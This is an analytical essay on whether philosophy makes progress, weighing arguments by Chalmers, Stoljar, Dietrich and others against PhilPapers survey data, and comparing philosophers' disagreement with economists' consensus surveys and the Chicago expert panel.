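One of Chalmers's objections to the spin-off reply is that the new sciences often left the original question open. Psychologists have learned a great deal about perception and memory but have not settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Chalmers thinks physicists and logicians have come closer to answering the questions they inherited, though perhaps not the biggest ones.

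One philosophical question that scientists later tested came from William Molyneux, who asked John Locke in the seventeenth century whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight if he suddenly gained it. Locke thought not. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported tests on five young people in India who had just had operations for blindness from birth. At first they could hardly match what they saw to what they had felt, but those who were retested did much better within days. This is good evidence for Locke's answer, although some philosophers reply that the patients may not yet have seen the shapes clearly enough for a fair test. Philosophers still disagree about another of Locke's questions, whether all our ideas come from experience. Of those surveyed in 2020, 43.9 percent were empiricists and 33.5 percent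 were rationalists, with some endorsing both views.

Chalmers also answers the charge that he starts counting too late. He replies that convergence can be measured from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. If philosophers have converged less since then because the most tractable questions had already gone, that explains the low convergence but doesn't refute it. Psychology, linguistics and economics became separate later, but he thinks the questions they resolved are a small fraction of the big questions philosophers had in 1809 or 1909, though he gives no count. Russell's 1912 book offers a partial check that supports him. Physicists have learned a vast amount about matter since then, but nobody has settled Russell's question of whether we can know what matter is like in itself, as opposed to how its parts are arranged.

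Chalmers's other, deeper objection is that the spin-off reply explains why the questions we call philosophical are mostly unsettled, whichever questions they happen to be, but not why free will is among them and the motion of thrown stones is not. Similarly, hospitals send healthy people home, which explains why everyone on the ward is ill but not why a particular patient has failed to recover. Chalmers considers the suggestion that all questions are equally ready for an answer and that luck determined which were settled, and he rightly finds it implausible. Something about the remaining questions, or about how well they suit human minds, must make them harder.

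Russell thought the departure of the sciences only partly explained why philosophy has so few settled answers, and that some philosophical questions would stay insoluble unless the human intellect acquired quite different powers. He may have been too pessimistic, since the right method for a question can arrive very late. But people have had mathematics and experiment for more than three centuries and have not settled the question of free will with them, which is some evidence that it differs from the questions that passed to the sciences.

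### Old problems and their successors

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved many of their own big problems without handing them over to other fields. People overlook this, he thinks, because they confuse a topic with a question. Historians have always been interested in the fall of Rome, but they no longer ask the same questions about it as their predecessors. Philosophers have likewise been interested in mind and body for centuries, but Descartes's question about them has an answer.

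Stoljar sets out Descartes's problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Every truth is about extension or depends on truths about extension.
2. Truths about thought are not about extension and do not depend on it.
3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes concluded that the first claim is false because minds are not material. Stoljar agrees that it is false, but because matter is not extension. Scientists and philosophers came to think that matter fills space and is not the same thing as space. Thought might therefore depend on matter even if it does not depend on extension, so Descartes's argument for an immaterial mind fails.

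Stoljar treats David Hume's problem of induction in the same way. Hume asked what entitles us to expect unobserved things to resemble observed ones, for example to believe that all emeralds are green because all those we have seen are green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume assumed that a belief about the world is reasonable only if we perceive that it is true or it follows logically from what we perceive. Almost no philosopher now accepts this, since evidence can make a conclusion probable without entailing it. Without the assumption, Stoljar says, Hume has given us no reason to think induction irrational.

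The Hume example is doubtful. Hume considered the reply that conclusions drawn from experience are probable. He answered that such reasoning assumes the future will resemble the past, so using it to justify that belief is circular. Giving up the demand for logical entailment does not remove the circularity, which many philosophers still regard as central to the problem.

The Descartes example is better, but it depends on how one counts questions. Peter Slezak (2018) objects in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* that Stoljar overlooks controversies about the mind that are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. For example, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial mind could move a body. Dualists still face a version of her question, because physicists seem able to explain every physical event by physical causes.

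Stoljar has a good reply to one form of this objection. If solving a problem required leaving no further problems, no field would ever make progress, since explaining what caused the Second World War raises the question of what caused those causes. He can say that today's problem about consciousness is a successor to Descartes's, not the same problem.

One way to decide whether a question has been settled is to ask whether the answer would have satisfied the person who asked it. Aristotle wanted to know why a thrown stone keeps moving, and Newton's physics explains why. Descartes wanted to know whether his mind could exist without his body. Philosophers, with a good deal of help from physicists, showed that his argument rested on a false premise, that matter is only extension. But this would not answer his question, which is still open.

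Stoljar also answers the complaint that philosophers make only negative progress. He argues that when three plausible claims conflict, the only possible solution is to reject one of them, so it is unfair to demand a solution that rejects nothing. This is a fair point about paradoxes, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what the mind is. On such questions, he says philosophers now give better information than they used to, citing the widely shared idea that conscious states consist of being aware of properties. But that idea leaves open whether conscious states are physical.

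From these cases he infers that philosophers have solved reasonably many big problems and should expect to solve more. The review of the book *Philosophical Methodology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2025) describes an "epistemologically standard" discipline as one with ordinary aims for inquiry, ordinary methods and a reasonable expectation of success. Most sceptics would grant that philosophy has ordinary aims, and some would grant that it has ordinary methods. But two examples, one of them disputed, are a small sample on which to base an expectation of success.

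### Aristotle on a modern campus

Eric Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, holds that philosophers have made no progress. He imagines Aristotle, able to speak English, visiting a present-day university. In a physics lecture, Aristotle faints when he learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and that an astronaut has demonstrated this on the moon. He faints again in biology when he learns about evolution. In a metaphysics class, he easily follows a lecture on essences and raises his hand to point out some mistakes. In an ethics class, he recognises virtue ethics at once and thinks the professor has left out important details.

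Dietrich supports the story by comparing what physicists and philosophers read. Physicists teach relativity from modern textbooks and do not read Einstein's 1905 papers, because they accept the theory and have found clearer ways to state it. Philosophers still study the original texts of Frege and Wittgenstein because, Dietrich argues, they regard the theories in them as interesting and important but not as true.

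The story is less convincing if Aristotle chooses different classes. In a logic class he would be nearly as lost as in a physics class. His logic can handle sentences such as "all men are mortal", but it cannot represent the difference between "every number is smaller than some number" and "some number is larger than every number". Frege showed how to represent that difference in 1879. In an ethics class, Aristotle would find no professor willing to defend his view that some people are slaves by nature.

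Dietrich answers both points. He regards new logical tools as a way of staying current, because they have not produced theories that philosophers generally accept. On slavery, he says that political leaders and activists changed people's minds and most philosophers had to catch up, with Locke on liberty and Mill on women's rights among the few exceptions. He also says that philosophers still cannot agree on why slavery is wrong. Chalmers similarly argues that philosophers' agreement that all people are equal reflects a change in society as a whole.

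The answer about slavery is strong. The answer about logic reduces Dietrich's thesis to the much weaker claim that philosophers have not come to agree on large theories. Even that claim has an exception, since nearly all the philosophers of medieval Europe believed in God and most respondents to the 2020 survey were atheists. Unless the atheists are wrong, this is progress on one of the biggest questions. But here too, educated people outside philosophy moved in the same direction, so it is hard to know how much of the change philosophical arguments produced.

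### Results that philosophers call settled

Chalmers once asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the field thinks establish their conclusions. Some of the suggestions correspond to questions in the 2020 survey. The table gives the share of respondents who still accepted or leaned towards the view that each argument is supposed to refute.

| Argument | View it opposes | Support in 2020 |
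|---|---|---|
| Hilary Putnam's argument that meanings depend partly on our surroundings | Internalism: what we think depends only on what is inside us | 26.4% |
| Edmund Gettier's counterexamples | Knowledge is justified true belief | 23.6% |
| The argument from evil | Theism | 18.9% |
| Relativity has no single present moment for the whole universe | Presentism: only the present exists | 18.4% |
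| Creatures with different brains could share a mental state | Identity theory: conscious states are brain states | 13.3% |
| Gödel's theorems | Formalism: mathematics is the manipulation of symbols | 6.2% |

Some of the survey questions don't exactly match the arguments. Putnam's argument was originally about the meanings of words, while the survey question is about thoughts, and Gödel's theorems are a problem for only some versions of formalism. But an argument is hardly decisive in Chalmers's sense if a quarter or a fifth of philosophers still hold the view it is supposed to refute. Chalmers reports that most of the suggestions he received were arguments against fairly specific views, and that there are almost no decisive arguments for positive answers to big questions.

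The usual example of a settled result comes from Gettier's three-page 1963 paper, which gives two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but does not seem to have knowledge. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Van Inwagen and Chalmers both treat Gettier's conclusion as something philosophers agree on. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, however, only about 63 percent clearly took Gettier's side, with 32.2 percent choosing some other analysis of knowledge and 30.6 percent saying that it has no analysis. Another 23.6 percent said that knowledge is justified true belief, and 13.9 percent gave another answer.

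Some of the 23.6 percent may have meant that knowledge is justified true belief in a demanding sense of "justified" that rules out cases like Smith's. Others may have chosen the most familiar phrase. But a few philosophers do defend the old analysis and argue that our reaction to the cases is mistaken. The survey does not show how many respondents belong to each group. It is also unclear how much opinion changed after 1963. Alvin Plantinga has remarked that it is surprisingly hard to find philosophers who explicitly stated the analysis before Gettier refuted it. If few philosophers held it, its rejection adds little to convergence.

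Philosophers reopened the question of whether identity can be contingent after Saul Kripke seemed to have settled it. Before 1970 it was common to say that water is H₂O but might not have been. Kripke argued that if "water" and "H₂O" each pick out the same thing in every possible situation, then water could not have been anything else. Dietrich accepts that this was a compelling demolition of the earlier view, but notes that Allan Gibbard was defending contingent identity by 1975. Gibbard's example was a statue and the lump of clay that composes it, which he took to be one thing although they might have been two. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 30.1 percent of respondents thought that a statue and its lump are one thing and 41.8 percent that they are two.

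David Lewis's result about conditionals comes closer to a proof. Suppose you roll a fair die. The probability that it lands on six, given that it lands on an even number, is 1/3. It is natural to think that this is also the probability of the statement "if it lands on an even number, it lands on six". In 1976 Lewis showed that this cannot be right in general. If the rule holds for everyone, it must also hold for someone who is about to learn whether the die landed on six:

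- If she learns that it did, the probability of a six given an even number becomes 1, so the rule gives the statement a probability of 1.
- If she learns that it did not, that probability becomes 0, and so does the probability of the statement.
- Before she learns either, her probability for the statement must be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. That is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0, or 1/6.

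The rule therefore gives both 1/3 and 1/6. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but philosophers have found ways to keep something very close to the rule. Ernest Adams held that conditionals are not true or false, so 1/3 measures how acceptable the statement is, not how likely it is to be true. Bas van Fraassen suggested that what a conditional means can vary with the speaker's beliefs, in which case the last step averages the probabilities of different statements. Lewis established that the rule is incompatible with the simplest account of what conditionals mean. Philosophers accept this result but still disagree about which account is correct.

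The decline of sense-datum theory is the best example, because the theory was once a leading view about a large question. Russell defended it in *The Problems of Philosophy*. He observed that a table's colour looks different from different places, although the table itself does not change, and inferred that we are directly aware of what he called sense-data, not of the table. G. E. Moore and many others in the early twentieth century held similar views. In 2020 only 5.0 percent of respondents favoured the theory.

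Chalmers cites sense-datum theory as a rare case in which many arguments together, rather than any single one, may have defeated a theory. One is that sense-data are hard to fit into a physical world, since nothing in the brain has the colours of a table. Another is that Russell's inference looks faulty. A newspaper can report a fire when there was no fire, and an experience might likewise represent the table as having a colour that nothing in the situation has. This is roughly the view of representationalists, who were the largest group in 2020, with 39.3 percent. The rest were mainly disjunctivists (15.6 percent), who think that seeing a table and hallucinating one are fundamentally different states, people who think that experiences have felt qualities beyond what they represent (15.1 percent), and people who rejected all the options or were undecided (28.1 percent).

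## Whether philosophy can progress without agreement

Philosophers of perception gave up sense-data without agreeing on a theory to replace them. If progress means that more people in a field come to share a true answer, they made little progress. But if the critics of sense-data are right, they did get rid of a popular mistake. Several philosophers think a subject can progress through gains of this kind, even if its members never agree on the big questions.

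### What survives without large convergence

Chalmers thinks philosophy has obviously made some progress. He denies only that there has been large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, where "large" means as much as in mathematics and the natural sciences. When he drops any one of the conditions in this claim, he finds a kind of progress that philosophers have plausibly made.

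A weaker claim is that philosophers have converged somewhat. Chalmers sees a major shift towards atheism and a minor one towards physicalism. He guesses, optimistically, that 10 to 20 percent more philosophers had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809. At 15 percentage points every two centuries, a view with 60 percent support would need more than 250 years to reach 80 percent. Such a slow shift would be progress only if the views that gained support are true.

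If progress need not be collective, it is enough that some individuals or schools have found the truth. Chalmers says that on his more optimistic days he can convince himself that he has done so on many questions. Perhaps he has, but philosophers who disagree with him can convince themselves of the same thing.

Outside the big questions, philosophers have converged on many smaller claims, most of them negative or conditional. Chalmers agrees with Timothy Williamson that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. The Aristotelian Society paper on the division of labour in philosophy points out that many small questions are interesting mainly because of what they might contribute to a larger debate. In the sciences, small results often add up to large answers, but philosophers' results are hard to combine because philosophers are reluctant to rely on each other's testimony.

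Chalmers's last option is to stop measuring progress by "convergence to the truth". Philosophers may understand the issues better, think of new positions and find better arguments without agreeing any more than before. Some of these achievements are worth more to an outsider than others.

### Clarifying a question

Philosophers once commonly assumed that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides on his own to do something, unaware that someone else would have made him decide the same way if he had hesitated. The man could not have done otherwise, but he seems responsible, because nobody interfered.

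Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's verdict, but those on both sides now distinguish two questions that "Do we have free will?" combines. One is whether we can ever do anything other than what we do. The other is whether we control our actions in the way that responsibility requires. A student who learns this distinction can ask about free will more precisely, but she still doesn't have the answer to either question, and her teachers disagree about both.

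### Ruling out views

According to the simplest form of utilitarianism, the right act is always the one with the best results. This seems to imply that a surgeon should secretly kill a healthy visitor if his organs would save five patients. Chalmers lists this objection among the candidates for an argument that nearly all philosophers accept.

Some utilitarians kept their view by moving to a two-level theory, on which people generally produce better results by following firm rules, such as never killing patients, than by calculating in each case. A good surgeon would therefore refuse to kill a patient. Chalmers thinks this response is typical. In his view, arguments rarely refute the whole of a general view such as utilitarianism or physicalism. They refute particular versions of it, and its defenders adopt versions that avoid the objection.

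Brennan is too quick to suggest that refutations may bring nobody nearer the truth if there are infinitely many theories. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so infinitely many rival theories cannot all have the same nonzero probability of being true. A few may be serious candidates while the rest have almost no chance, in which case refuting a serious candidate does bring us nearer the truth.

How much a refutation matters depends on where the refuted theory's probability goes. Suppose someone gives simple utilitarianism a credence of 0.2, the two-level version 0.1 and all other theories together 0.7. She then rejects the simple version and divides its 0.2 among the rest in proportion to their credences. Her credence in utilitarianism as a whole falls from 0.3 to 0.125, so she has learned something about the big question of whether utilitarianism is true. But a committed utilitarian would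 probably move the whole 0.2 to the two-level version. Her credence in utilitarianism would stay at 0.3, and she would have learned only which version to favor.

Brennan also objects that refuted views return. W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, with no formula for ranking them. Brennan describes Ross's theory as once dead and cites a 2004 book by Robert Audi that revived it. His other example is Wilbur Urban, a president of the American Philosophical Association, who in 1925 listed among philosophy's recent achievements that nobody was moving back towards Kant, though there were many Kantians eighty years later.

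These examples show that philosophers can be wrong about whether a general approach is finished. The original refutations may still have succeeded, since Brennan grants that the old doctrines come back in better forms. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident when philosophers tell her that a specific version of a theory fails, but she should be less confident when they say that nobody will ever defend anything like it again.

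### Mapping what a view commits one to

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument has not persuaded most philosophers that determinism rules out free will, but it has made clear what compatibilists have to accept. If determinism is true, then either the remote past or the laws of nature would have been different if you had acted differently this morning. This follows from the definition of determinism, so both sides can agree on it.

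Lewis accepted the consequence that you could have done something such that, if you had done it, a law of nature would have been broken. He denied that this gives you the power to break laws, since your act itself would not have broken the law. Van Inwagen still found the position unbelievable. The two agreed about what compatibilism implies but disagreed about whether that implication is acceptable.

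Beebee wants philosophers to look for positions that withstand examination, so for her, results of this kind are the goal. She thinks that once philosophers know which sets of beliefs are coherent, they have no further task of discovering which set is true. This view fits what many philosophers do, and permanent disagreement would not threaten it. But a set of beliefs can be coherent and mostly false, and people who ask whether they have free will want to know more than which answers are consistent. Chalmers concedes that truth may be out of reach in philosophy, but says that aiming at something else involves "something of a lowering of our sights".

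### Progress without justification or convergence

In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton (2022) try to keep truth as the aim without requiring agreement. They ask whether disagreement in any field is incompatible with progress, or only hinders it or makes it hard to recognise. As an example from outside philosophy, they quote two cognitive scientists who called the lack of an agreed theory about one simple kind of reasoning "a small disaster" for their field.

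Dellsén and colleagues consider two arguments that disagreement and progress are incompatible. According to the first, disagreement among equals deprives experts of justification, so the experts do not know the answer, and therefore they have made no progress. Dellsén and colleagues reject the last step. If researchers in a young science whose theories have nearly all turned out false finally hit on a true one, they have good reason to doubt it and perhaps do not know that it is true, but it would be odd to say that they had made no progress. Evidence and arguments promote progress because they help people find true theories, but having evidence and arguments is not itself progress.

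The second argument is that a divided field has no collective answer and therefore has not progressed. Dellsén and colleagues reply that progress comes in degrees. If a collective answer required 80 percent agreement, a rise in support for a true theory from 75 to 85 percent would be progress but a rise from 65 to 75 percent would not, which seems arbitrary. This is a good objection to a threshold, but it has little force against Chalmers, who measures convergence by degree. He counts a small amount of convergence as "a sort of progress" and complains that philosophy has less of it than physics.

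They offer two accounts of how a field could progress without agreement. On the first, a field progresses when its experts' answers get closer to the truth on average. Suppose ten experts all accept a theory that scores 0.4 for closeness to the truth, and five of them switch to one that scores 0.6. The average rises to 0.5, so the field has progressed, although its experts agreed completely before and are now evenly split.

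The other account concerns understanding, which it defines as a roughly correct grasp of what something depends on. Someone who understands why a car hit a tree sees that the bald tyre and the icy road contributed and that the colour of the car did not. On this account, a field progresses on a question when the information it makes public puts the relevant people in a better position to understand, regardless of what the experts themselves believe. Suppose an act is right if it follows a rule whose adoption would be expected to produce the most happiness. Then publishing a clear defence of that theory would be progress in ethics, even if most ethicists rejected it and its author did not believe it.

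Both accounts make it plausible that progress does not require agreement, but the second is less reassuring about philosophy than it first appears. Dellsén and colleagues admit that readers who find the experts divided may not know where to look for accurate information, and may suspend judgment and understand no more than before. In their example of harmless disagreement, the critics do not publish. Philosophers do publish their criticisms, and a student of ethics will find clear defences of rule utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics and have to work out which, if any, is true.

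Dellsén and colleagues argue, more cautiously, that disagreement can slow progress, because people who keep arguing about one question have less time for others, but can also help by making researchers less biased towards their own theories. It also makes progress harder to recognise. On either account, saying whether philosophers have advanced requires knowing which answers are closer to the truth, and philosophers disagree about that. They conclude that disagreement "calls for humility, not despair". Their argument allows for progress in philosophy but does not show that there has been any.

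### Understanding as the goal

Keren (2023), in *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy*, questions the sceptic's assumption that philosophers primarily aim to find true answers. Keren argues that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems. Widespread disagreement would then not be a sign of failure. It might even help, because, as John Stuart Mill thought, people understand the grounds for their views better when they have to argue with someone who really rejects them. In the 2020 survey, a majority of philosophers accepted or leaned towards understanding as the aim of philosophy.

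Keren imagines a kind of brain activity that occurs only when someone is considering a true philosophical claim. With a scanner that detected it, philosophers could find out whether moral realism is true and still have no idea why. They would presumably go on working, which suggests that they want more than correct answers, but they could still want correct answers too. Someone who has worried for years about whether there is a god would surely use the scanner, and would be right to think that she had learned the most important thing.

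Chalmers argues that truth is the primary aim of much philosophy, because most analytic philosophers put forward claims as true and argue for them. The survey result weakens this argument, but truth and understanding are hard to separate as aims in practice. A philosopher who argues that determinism rules out free will is trying both to understand the problem and to get it right.

Brennan would object that understanding is the wrong kind of good. If accepting a theory cured tooth decay, he says, accepting it would be good, but that would not make it a good theory. Likewise, philosophy might be worth studying because it teaches critical thinking, but so might logic puzzles. His inquirer wants true answers to philosophical questions. *Unreliable Philosophy* asks whether that goal is so important, but Brennan can reply that many people take up philosophy because they want those answers.

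This objection is weaker against understanding than against critical thinking, because Brennan himself counts understanding as "reasonably truth-like" and would accept a defence based on it. But the defence depends on what philosophers are supposed to understand. To understand what makes acts right, in the sense Dellsén and colleagues have in mind, ethicists need a roughly accurate account of it. Ethicists with incompatible theories cannot all have one, so the survey splits limit how many of them understand rightness much as they limit how many are right about it. If philosophers only need to understand the problem, a Kantian and a utilitarian can both do so. But that is much further from what Brennan's inquirer wanted, because she could understand the problem of free will thoroughly and still not know whether she has free will.

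### Whether an ideal community would agree

*Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (Helton 2022) challenges the assumption, shared by most people in this debate, that philosophers would agree if everything went well. It describes two very large communities of philosophers that last for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the central questions. For example, they all think morality is entirely a matter of maximising pleasure, and they argue only about which version of this view to accept. In the other, no consensus lasts. For a while most people believe it would be bad to spend one's whole life in a machine that supplies pleasant experiences, then a new generation argues that it might not be so bad.

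Helton thinks the first community, whose members agree, must have gone wrong somewhere, while the second, whose members disagree, might be ideal. She thinks this even if nobody enforces the shared views and people reached them through good arguments. She found that many philosophers share this reaction, but not all. To those who don't, she points out that it is hard to imagine good reasons bringing millions of philosophers to lasting agreement. More skilful use of existing methods seems unlikely to do this. For example, when philosophers began to reflect on what theories of truth are for, some concluded that several theories are correct, which added another position to the debate.

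She concludes that either lasting agreement on at least some central questions is a sign that a philosophical community is defective, or our present methods are so crude that they will fail however skillfully we use them.

The second option is close to what the sceptic already believes, so Helton's argument helps defenders of philosophy only if the first is true. The main support for the first is a suspicion that may have other causes. Large communities that have agreed for centuries about God or morality have often done so because of upbringing or coercion, and it is difficult to set this aside when told to. Nobody thinks less of astronomers for having agreed for centuries that the earth goes round the sun. If someone proved that there is a god as rigorously as mathematicians prove theorems, a community that kept disagreeing would be the defective one. Smith's doubts about whether agreement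 among philosophers indicates truth are a reason not to rely on that agreement, but not a reason to avoid it.

Helton accepts that if her first option is correct, philosophers could not be aiming at collective knowledge of the answers to those questions. They might aim instead to know how the various views fit together, or to understand the subject in some other way.

### What this leaves of philosophers' expertise

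Suppose a member of parliament supports an assisted dying bill because he thinks people have the right to decide when their own lives end. If he asks a moral philosopher for advice, she can point out that this reason applies equally to healthy people, so he must either accept a much wider law or find a further reason to limit this one to the dying. She can also tell him which familiar arguments on each side rest on a confusion.

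He has good reason to trust her about these things, and they go slightly beyond what Licon called second-order expertise. She is telling him that one claim follows from another, which is a truth about the subject and not just a report of what philosophers have said. Philosophers can therefore have absolute expertise on many negative and conditional questions while lacking it on the big ones.

Keren cites Christoph Jäger's account of "Socratic authority", which belongs to people who are good at helping others understand. This describes the philosopher's role here well. She can improve the member's reasoning without asking him to adopt her conclusion, and he may vote more wisely as a result.

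But if he asks her whether the bill is right, her skill in clarifying the question gives him little reason to accept her answer, because other philosophers with the same skill would answer differently while agreeing with most of what she has explained to him. She may still be somewhat more likely than he is to be right, but evidence that she understands the problem does not establish that. Establishing it would require some record of philosophers' answers turning out to be true.

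## How far economists agree

Economists trying to settle a dispute have evidence that philosophers lack, including data on prices and employment and, sometimes, what happens after a government takes their advice. They also have a reputation for never agreeing, which makes them a good test of whether people can disagree as much as philosophers do and still be experts.

### Thirty years of the same questions

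In 1976 J. R. Kearl and colleagues sent American economists a list of propositions and asked whether they agreed with each. Richard Alston, Kearl and Michael Vaughan ran a similar survey in 1990, and Dan Fuller and Doris Geide-Stevenson ran two more in 2000 and 2011. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez 2021) reports the latest wave, which began in December 2020. The American Economic Association emailed about 8,100 members willing to take surveys, and about 22 percent gave usable answers. Removing likely duplicates and people who worked abroad left 1,436 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics.

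Respondents could agree with a proposition, agree with provisos, or disagree. There were three tests for consensus:

- At least 67 percent are on the same side, counting agreement with provisos as agreement.
- The three answers are not equally popular, according to a chi-squared test, which estimates how easily chance could have produced the split if they were.
- An entropy index is 0.80 or lower. The index adds up −p log₂ p for the share p giving each answer and divides by log₂ 3, so it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if they split evenly.

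On whether tariffs and import quotas usually reduce economic welfare, 69.3 percent of respondents agreed, 25.4 percent agreed with provisos and 5.3 percent disagreed. The entropy of these responses is 1.09 bits, and dividing by 1.58, the maximum for three possible answers, gives an index of 0.69. A proposition has "strong" consensus if it passes all three tests, "substantial" consensus if it passes two and "moderate" consensus if it passes one.

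These labels overstate how much economists agree. With more than a thousand respondents, almost any uneven split passes the chi-squared test, so there can be very little agreement behind a moderate consensus. Economists split 50–50 over whether a fall in unemployment raises inflation in the short run, and that counts as moderate consensus. On whether the economy tends toward a natural rate of unemployment, 35 percent agreed, 39 percent agreed with provisos and 26 percent disagreed, which counts as substantial consensus.

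Of the 46 propositions in the latest wave, 15 had strong consensus, 14 substantial, 16 moderate and one none. Economists had answered 22 of them in every wave since 1990, and the number of these with strong consensus rose from two in 1990 to seven in 2020. Here is the percentage who agreed, with or without provisos, on some of them:

| Proposition | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
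| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce economic welfare | 95 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Tax cuts or public spending significantly stimulate an economy with spare capacity | 91 | 86 | 81 | 94 |
| The government should enforce antitrust laws vigorously | 70 | 73 | 87 | 93 |
| Incomes in the US should be more equal | 68 | 68 | 77 | 86 |
| A large federal deficit harms the economy | 86 | 80 | 75 | 61 |
| A minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 82 | 73 | 74 | 65 |
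| A large trade deficit harms the economy | 67 | 51 | 63 | 35 |

Some of the increase in agreement is a return to an earlier position. Economists were nearly as united about fiscal stimulus in 1990 as in 2020, and doubts grew in between. Fuller and Geide-Stevenson (2014), in *Consensus Among Economists*, found that economists' views on macroeconomics in 2011 were closer to those in the 1990 survey than to those in 2000.

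The rise in support for more equal incomes is steadier, but it may partly reflect a change in who answered. In the latest wave, 47 percent of those who gave their politics were liberal or very liberal and 11 percent were conservative or very conservative. Earlier waves did not report political leanings, so we can't tell whether economists changed their minds or different economists replied.

The minimum wage is the most instructive case of lost agreement. In the early 1990s David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no sign that the increase had cost jobs. Other economists disputed the finding, which led to a long argument over data and methods. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the largest shifts in opinion, though they did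 not test this. If the old majority was too confident, economists learned something by becoming more divided, even though the change would count as a decline on a measure of convergence.

The answers to economic questions can also change. A large federal deficit may do more harm when interest rates are high than when they are near zero, so the economists of 1990 and 2020 could both have been right. The answer to whether we have free will presumably did not change between 1990 and 2020, so a shift of opinion among philosophers means that some of them were wrong before or are wrong now.

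### The Chicago panel

Since 2011 the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked a panel of about 40 prominent economists from seven leading American departments to respond to statements about policy. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the first 80 questions. They counted an answer as dissent only if it opposed the prevailing view, so "uncertain" never counted. Six percent of answers were dissents, and 32 of the questions had none. A University of Bristol blog post gives a similar figure, about 8 percent, for nearly 400 questions put to this panel and its European counterpart.

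By the same measure, 19 percent of philosophers dissent from the majority about God and 32 percent about whether the mind is physical. But the measure makes economists look more united because it doesn't count "uncertain" as dissent. When the panel considered the claim that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012, 41 percent were uncertain and everyone else who gave an opinion disagreed. Gordon and Dahl count this as a consensus. If "uncertain" is treated as a separate answer, 30 percent of responses across the panel's questions differ from the most common one.

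Many people think of economists as belonging to two camps, a free-market one based in Chicago and a more interventionist one based at Harvard and MIT. Gordon and Dahl looked for these camps in several ways:

- Economists who had the same employer, or had taken their doctorates at the same university, agreed with each other no more than other pairs did.
- Two panellists who had worked in Washington for different parties were no more likely to disagree than any other two.
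- On questions about redistribution or market failure, Gordon and Dahl identified the answer that Chicago price theory suggests. If there were camps, some panellists would have given that answer consistently and others would have consistently rejected it. The pattern fitted a single population with individual quirks.

This does not show that economists are free of ideology, since members of a small elite panel who answer under their own names may be careful to stay close to the published evidence. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries whether they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each statement. Participants agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream source or to no one. Economists evidently give some weight to who is speaking, and this could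 produce agreement that has little to do with evidence.

Gordon and Dahl's most important result is that panellists agreed more on well-studied questions. When a question had a large literature, or undergraduate price theory answered it directly, panellists were 23 to 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain and 7 to 8 points less likely to dissent than on questions nobody had studied. They disagreed most over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly boost American exports, a new question with no obvious party line.

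Philosophers still disagree about free will and the existence of God, despite the enormous literatures on both. If research leads economists to agree but not philosophers, that is evidence for the sceptic's claim that philosophical methods work less well. But Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves, and economists may write more about questions that data can answer, which weakens the evidence. Economists also agreed about as much on questions covered by textbook theory as on questions with a large literature, so the result does not separate the effect of evidence from that of shared training.

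### Direction, size and values

Economists who give different advice may disagree about what effect a policy will have, how large that effect will be, or whether the result is worth having. The Chicago panel now tries to separate the first two questions. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, its polls since September 2022 have called an effect "measurable" if its direction is clear and "substantial" if it is large enough to matter.

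In one Clark Center poll, 83 percent of the panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that disruption from new tariffs and trade wars would measurably slow global growth, and only 2 percent disagreed. The panel was much more divided over whether doubling the tariffs on Chinese solar components would substantially boost clean-technology jobs in America, with 19 percent agreeing, 49 percent disagreeing and 32 percent uncertain.

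Economists can agree about the size of an effect. In a 2025 Clark Center poll, 68 percent disagreed that matching other countries' tariffs and taxes would substantially reduce the US trade deficit, and 4 percent agreed. But 56 percent were uncertain whether the threat of retaliation makes a trade war substantially less likely, which depends on how governments behave. The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) describes an October 2025 conference where experts broadly agreed that American tariffs would damage the economy but disagreed about how much.

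Forecasts about artificial intelligence divide economists in a similar way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which let them separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about the effects. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but they varied more under the assumption of rapid progress, for which there is little past data. *Divergent* (2026), a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco, reports that nearly 60 percent of respondents to a February 2026 Clark Center poll expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

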